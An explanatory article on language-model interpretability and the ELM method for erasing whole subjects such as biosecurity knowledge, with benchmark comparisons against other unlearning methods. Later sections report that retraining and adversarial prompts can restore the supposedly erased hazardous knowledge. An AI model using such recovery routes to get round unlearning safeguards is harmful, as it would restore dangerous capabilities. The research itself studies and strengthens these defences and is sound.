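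Feucht and colleagues describe the lenses as finding "subspaces", smaller sets of directions devoted to meaning or to written form. One head's matrix has a rank of at most 128, so it can produce at most 128 independent directions. Eighty heads together cover all 4,096 dimensions, so neither lens projects onto a true subspace. The researchers therefore kept only the strongest directions of each lens. Keeping as few as 256 directions preserved accuracy but did not improve it. In the January slides, Feucht presented this as a problem for the idea of a semantic subspace, and was unsure whether the work, which had appeared at a workshop, should become a full paper. All the results come from Llama-2-7b.

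The token lens also gives some evidence about how much of a word's spelling remains at its last token, but the test was not designed to measure that. The datasets include words split into several tokens, such as "Athens" ("Ath" and "ens"), and names as long as "Sequoia National Park", but the researchers did not report accuracy separately by number of tokens. A high score on verb forms could come mostly from single-token words, where none of the spelling has to come from an earlier position. The researchers also used the best-scoring layer for each task when they tested the rank. Token erasure is a change between particular layers, so these scores can't show how much of a split word's spelling is left at a given depth.

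### Does the model do this arithmetic itself?

The lens experiments show that a researcher can do arithmetic on hidden states, but not whether the model does anything similar. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had found evidence that it sometimes does in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. In models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, a key step in naming a capital, capitalizing a word or forming a past tense amounted to adding a vector, usually in an MLP. They found this mechanism only when the model had to recall something from training, not when it could retrieve the answer from the prompt, which is what induction heads do.

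Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, looked for similar arithmetic in six models. They reduced the hidden states to 30 main directions and tried to predict an answer's position along each one from a weighted sum of the positions of the question word and the separator after it. The best directions gave a fit (R²) of 0.65 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.02 or less when they shuffled the answers. Disturbing the three best directions changed the model's answer at least 70% of the time in eleven of twelve combinations of model and task. Disturbing the three worst changed it at most 25% of the time. The best directions therefore affect the answer, but this does not show that the model finds the right answer by adding vectors.

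Tokenizers often have separate entries for "walk", "walking" and "Walk". In a practical test, *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2026) replaced many such entries with sums, so that "walked" becomes the vector for "walk" plus a shared vector for the past tense. Reif and colleagues left the main model unchanged and trained only small added modules. Across five languages, this freed 10% to 40% of the token list with minimal effect on performance, so the model can evidently work with word forms built by addition. These vectors are at the model's input and output, though, so the result doesn't establish that hidden states in the middle layers have the same structure.

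*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives a reason for caution here, since it shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition and not with its circular representation of the months. Feucht and colleagues traced most of that addition to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons. Disabling them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each size of circle that the probes for addition had found.

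Parallelogram arithmetic assumes that a relation is a straight step of the same length and direction everywhere, so it is unclear how the lens results fit with curved patterns like these. Feucht was wondering about this in January. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which Feucht co-wrote, addresses a related problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for breaking hidden states into separate features, each a straight direction. According to Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), the researchers studied how these straight features can reconstruct curved shapes, and built a method that uses them to discover the shapes automatically.

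## Can knowledge of a whole subject be removed from a model?

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht, Marks and Bau, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method meant to remove what a model knows about a whole subject, such as biological weapons or the Harry Potter novels. Gandikota is the first author. The final version appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

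On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues list several reasons to erase a subject, including copyright, privacy, bias and dangerous knowledge. The obvious way is to train a new model without the relevant texts, but this is very expensive for a large model. Another way is to reverse the usual training on those texts so that the model gets worse at predicting them, but this tends to damage the rest of the model.

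The paper sets four criteria for a successful erasure. Innocence means that the model shows no knowledge of the subject. Specificity means that it keeps its other abilities. Seamlessness means that it still writes fluent text when the subject comes up. Robustness means that specially designed prompts cannot bring the knowledge back. A model can easily meet one criterion while failing others. For example, a model that outputs only gibberish meets the innocence criterion but fails on specificity and seamlessness.

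### Using the model as its own classifier

To train a model towards ignorance of a subject, the researchers need to know what probabilities an ignorant model would give to each next token. They have no such model, so they calculate the probabilities from the original one. Their starting point is that the opening of a text works like a class label for the rest. After "Here is a text about biology", a model gives a chapter from a biology textbook a much higher probability than a news story about finance. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives the probability of the label when the text is known:

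P(label | text) = P(text | label) · P(label) / P(text)

The model can therefore classify a text without a separate classifier. The paper calls this introspective, but it only requires comparing the probabilities the model gives after different openings.

ELM uses two labels. One opening presents the text as the work of an expert in the subject, and the other as the work of a novice. When we apply Bayes' rule to both and divide, P(text) cancels:

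P(novice | text) / P(expert | text) = k · P(text | novice) / P(text | expert)

Here k is P(novice) / P(expert), which is the same for every text and so makes no difference to which texts count as more novice-like. Gandikota and colleagues multiply the original probabilities by this ratio, raised to a power η that sets the strength of the erasure. For a single next token, the target is:

target(token) ∝ P(token) · [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

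All the probabilities also depend on the text so far. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the results by their total makes them add up to one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the text so far is "Harry's best friend is", and the model considers only two tokens, "Ron" at 0.6 and "Tom" at 0.4. After the expert opening, the probabilities are 0.8 for "Ron" and 0.2 for "Tom". After the novice opening, they are 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1:

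"Ron": 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.15

"Tom": 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 1.6

The total is 1.75, so the target probability is 0.15 / 1.75, or about 0.09, for "Ron" and about 0.91 for "Tom". The formula doesn't need a list of facts about Harry Potter, because comparing the two openings shows which tokens depend on knowing the books.

The researchers set η to 500. If we take the formula literally, a token whose novice-to-expert ratio is just 1% higher than another's would gain a roughly 145-fold advantage (1.01 to the power of 500), and the original probabilities would hardly matter. This might help explain why ELM's output sometimes makes little sense, which the researchers attribute to a modification that may be "overly aggressive".

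### Training towards the target

Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses, which are measures of error:

total loss = λ₁ · erase + λ₂ · retain + λ₃ · fluency

The erase loss measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities are from the target on passages about the unwanted subject. For biosecurity, the researchers used 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters. The retain loss measures the same difference on other passages, where the target is the original model's probabilities.

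The researchers add the fluency loss for smaller models, which otherwise tend to produce gibberish when the erased subject comes up. They use the modified probabilities to generate continuations of prompts about the subject, then train the edited model to write such continuations. Before each continuation, they insert a stock remark that the topic is harmful and that it would be nicer to discuss something else.

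This remark fits poorly with the researchers' stated ideal, a model that behaves as if it had never encountered the subject. Such a model would have no basis for calling the subject harmful. Also, if the edited model changes the topic at the right moment, something in it must still detect the topic.

The researchers leave the original weights unchanged and train low-rank adapters, pairs of narrow matrices whose product is added to a layer's weights. In Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, they put adapters of rank 4 on layers 4 to 7. These layers gave the best results in their search, which is consistent with the earlier finding that facts about a subject gather in early and middle layers.

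### What the edited models could still answer

The main test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. To measure specificity, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. To measure seamlessness, they had the edited model write about the erased subject and used another model to calculate the text's perplexity. Perplexity is lower when text is easier to predict.

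They compared ELM with two earlier methods. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that its hidden states for unwanted passages move towards a random vector. Representation Noising (RepNoise) tries to make the hidden states for harmful text look like random noise. The first three number columns below are percentages:

| Model | Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
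|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 3.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama3-70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
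| | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |
| | ELM without fluency loss | 32.1 | 28.0 | 75.7 | 4.3 |

ELM brings every model close to chance on the WMDP questions and lowers MMLU scores by about two points. On Zephyr-7B, RMU does nearly as well on both WMDP subjects and lowers the MMLU score slightly less, so ELM's main advantage there is fluency. For the largest model, ELM doesn't need the fluency term in its training loss. Gandikota and colleagues suggest this is because larger models classify their own text more precisely.

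ELM's lead over RMU looks much bigger on Llama3-8B-Instruct, but a lot of it is probably due to RMU's settings, which the researchers tuned on the base version of the model and reused for the Instruct version. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used RMU to lower the same model's WMDP accuracy to 27%, with MMLU at 60%.

Perplexity is also a questionable measure of fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict. On the base version of Llama3-8B, the original model's text had a perplexity of 9.1, and all three erasure methods brought it below 5. Erasing biosecurity knowledge is unlikely to have improved the model's writing on the subject.

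The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Zephyr-7B. Without the erase loss, biosecurity accuracy stayed at 64.8%. Without the retain loss, MMLU fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Without the fluency loss, perplexity rose to 29.8. Training all the weights in the chosen layers instead of using adapters lowered biosecurity accuracy a little further, to 25.4%, but cut MMLU to 45.2%.

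The most informative of these tests replaced the novice-expert target with random values. Biosecurity accuracy then fell only to 57.9%, so the model's own classification seems to matter a great deal for that subject. But cybersecurity accuracy fell to 28.7%, almost as low as with the full method, so a low score there is weak evidence that the classification caused it. However, the researchers found that random targets led to incoherent text.

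Knowledge of Harry Potter was harder to remove. Using 3,000 excerpts from the novels, ELM lowered Llama-2-7B Chat's accuracy on four-option questions about the subject from 66.4% to 38.3%, while the model's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. RMU lowered accuracy to 51.0%, though the researchers say a more thorough search for settings might improve that result. WhoIsHarryPotter, a 2023 method that trains a model on altered versions of the text, lowered accuracy to 58.6%. ELM's 38.3% was the best result of the three, but it is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

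Gandikota and colleagues then trained linear probes to answer the WMDP questions from Zephyr-7B's hidden states. The probes did little better than chance at every layer after ELM or RMU, but they recovered some knowledge after RepNoise, especially about cybersecurity. As with token erasure, a linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

The researchers also measured the activation norm, which is the size of the hidden states. On text about the erased subjects, both ELM and RMU made the norm abnormal in early layers. It returned to normal by the middle layers with ELM but stayed abnormal through the last layer with RMU. The researchers suspect that this late disruption makes RMU's text less fluent. ELM's return to normal would also fit with an edit that interferes with looking up facts and leaves the later work of writing sentences alone, but they did not test this by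 intervening on the later layers.

### Does the knowledge come back?

A model that has lost a subject should have to learn it again from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues trained the ELM version of Zephyr-7B on the same passages they had used to erase the subjects. Biosecurity accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering just over a third of the loss, and cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.4%. They conclude that retraining can restore the knowledge but that ELM makes this harder.

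This result is hard to interpret because the passages may contain answers to the questions, so the model could have recovered old knowledge or learned the facts anew. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues used a better test in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025). They erased eleven subjects, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, and asked 50 open questions about each. They then trained the edited models on text about the subject, with any passage that answered those questions removed. If accuracy still recovers, the model probably had the knowledge all along.

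They tested ELM and RMU alongside their own method, PISCES, which uses sparse autoencoders to find features associated with the unwanted subject in the vectors that MLP neurons write, then edits those features out of the weights. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The "Similar subjects" column gives accuracy before the further training. If the erased subject is Harry Potter, similar subjects would be *The Lord of the Rings* or Marvel.

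| Model | Method | Erased subject | Erased subject after further training | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 53.9 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8b-it | ELM | 21.2 | 103.1 | 71.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 93.2 | 86.7 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 65.4 | 87.6 |

On Llama, the ELM model recovered all of its original accuracy, within the margin of error. This is the strongest evidence that ELM mostly blocks access to knowledge rather than removing it from the weights. PISCES does better, but half to two thirds of the original accuracy still returns.

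The comparison is not entirely fair to ELM, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave it only the Wikipedia article on each subject as erasure text, while Gandikota and colleagues used thousands of passages. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for every method, model and subject.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much knowledge ELM removes, even without further training. Fan and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write free-form answers to WMDP questions, and used a language model to check whether each reply implied the correct answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time. After ELM, the figure was 38%, the highest among the twelve erasure methods tested. With two other judges, the ELM figures were 40% and 31%. RMU scored 16%, but a method can also score low by breaking the model's ability to write, and the sample reply from the RMU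 version was meaningless.

Gandikota and colleagues could not recover the erased knowledge with automatically generated adversarial prompts, but Fan and colleagues found that ELM had almost no resistance to such prompts.

### Damage to nearby subjects

ELM also weakens knowledge outside the erased subject. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge some loss on closely related subjects and expect it to be worst where knowledge is deeply interconnected. MMLU scores can fail to reflect this loss because most MMLU questions are unrelated to the erased subject. In the PISCES comparison, the ELM version of Gemma kept 89.3% of its MMLU accuracy but only 53.9% of its accuracy on similar subjects.

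In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with biology. On Llama-3.1-8B, ELM lowered biosecurity accuracy from 68.3% to 41.4%, and accuracy on ordinary school and college biology from 76.8% to 62.2%. RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy further, to 34.5%, but ordinary biology accuracy less, to 67.8%. A language model rated the fluency of text on biological topics from 0 to 2. The original model scored 1.24, RMU 0.56 and ELM 0.25, which reverses the two methods' ranking by perplexity on Zephyr-7B.

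ELM did better on cybersecurity, where it beat RMU on both erasure (30.8% against 33.7%) and fluency (0.99 against 0.68). CRISP and PISCES are rival erasure methods, so their teams had a reason to favor their own methods over ELM, but no such reason to favor RMU over it.

In one sample from the ELM paper, the edited Zephyr-7B was asked about a viral protein's role in cancer and drifted to computer viruses, then to the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. The text is fluent and mostly grammatical but useless as an answer, and a reader would notice at once that something was wrong with the model.

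In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, including Gandikota (2025), measured how far the damage spreads. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biosecurity questions, found related Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each topic, and generated about 353,000 questions from the articles. All eight erasure methods did the most damage close to the target. After erasure with ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, whereas some other methods caused large losses at every distance. The pattern for ELM was nearly identical in four model families, so it seems to come from the method rather than any particular model.

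Results on the same benchmark also suggest that the erasure is too narrow. Accuracy fell much further on the WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings instead of the underlying concepts. But ELM is trained on passages, not on the WMDP questions, so memorized phrasing can't be the whole explanation. The new questions, which come from Wikipedia, may be easier to answer from general knowledge. Either way, a near-chance score on WMDP does not show that knowledge of the surrounding subject is gone.

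Two methods with similar test scores may have changed a model in different ways. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much erasure changes the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. With RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the change was 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% for general text. The edit was therefore confined to the right fields, but it affected harmless text in those fields almost as much as hazardous text. They tested twelve methods, but not ELM.

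Gandikota and colleagues tested erasure only in English, so they don't know whether an edited model would still answer in another language. This is a serious gap because Feucht's work on concept induction heads found that a word's meaning can carry over between languages inside a model. Gandikota and colleagues warn in their impact statement that ELM could create a "false sense of security" if a model retains harmful knowledge that their tests miss, and that unlearning should not be the only safeguard. They add that someone could use the method to remove legitimate knowledge from a model without telling its users.
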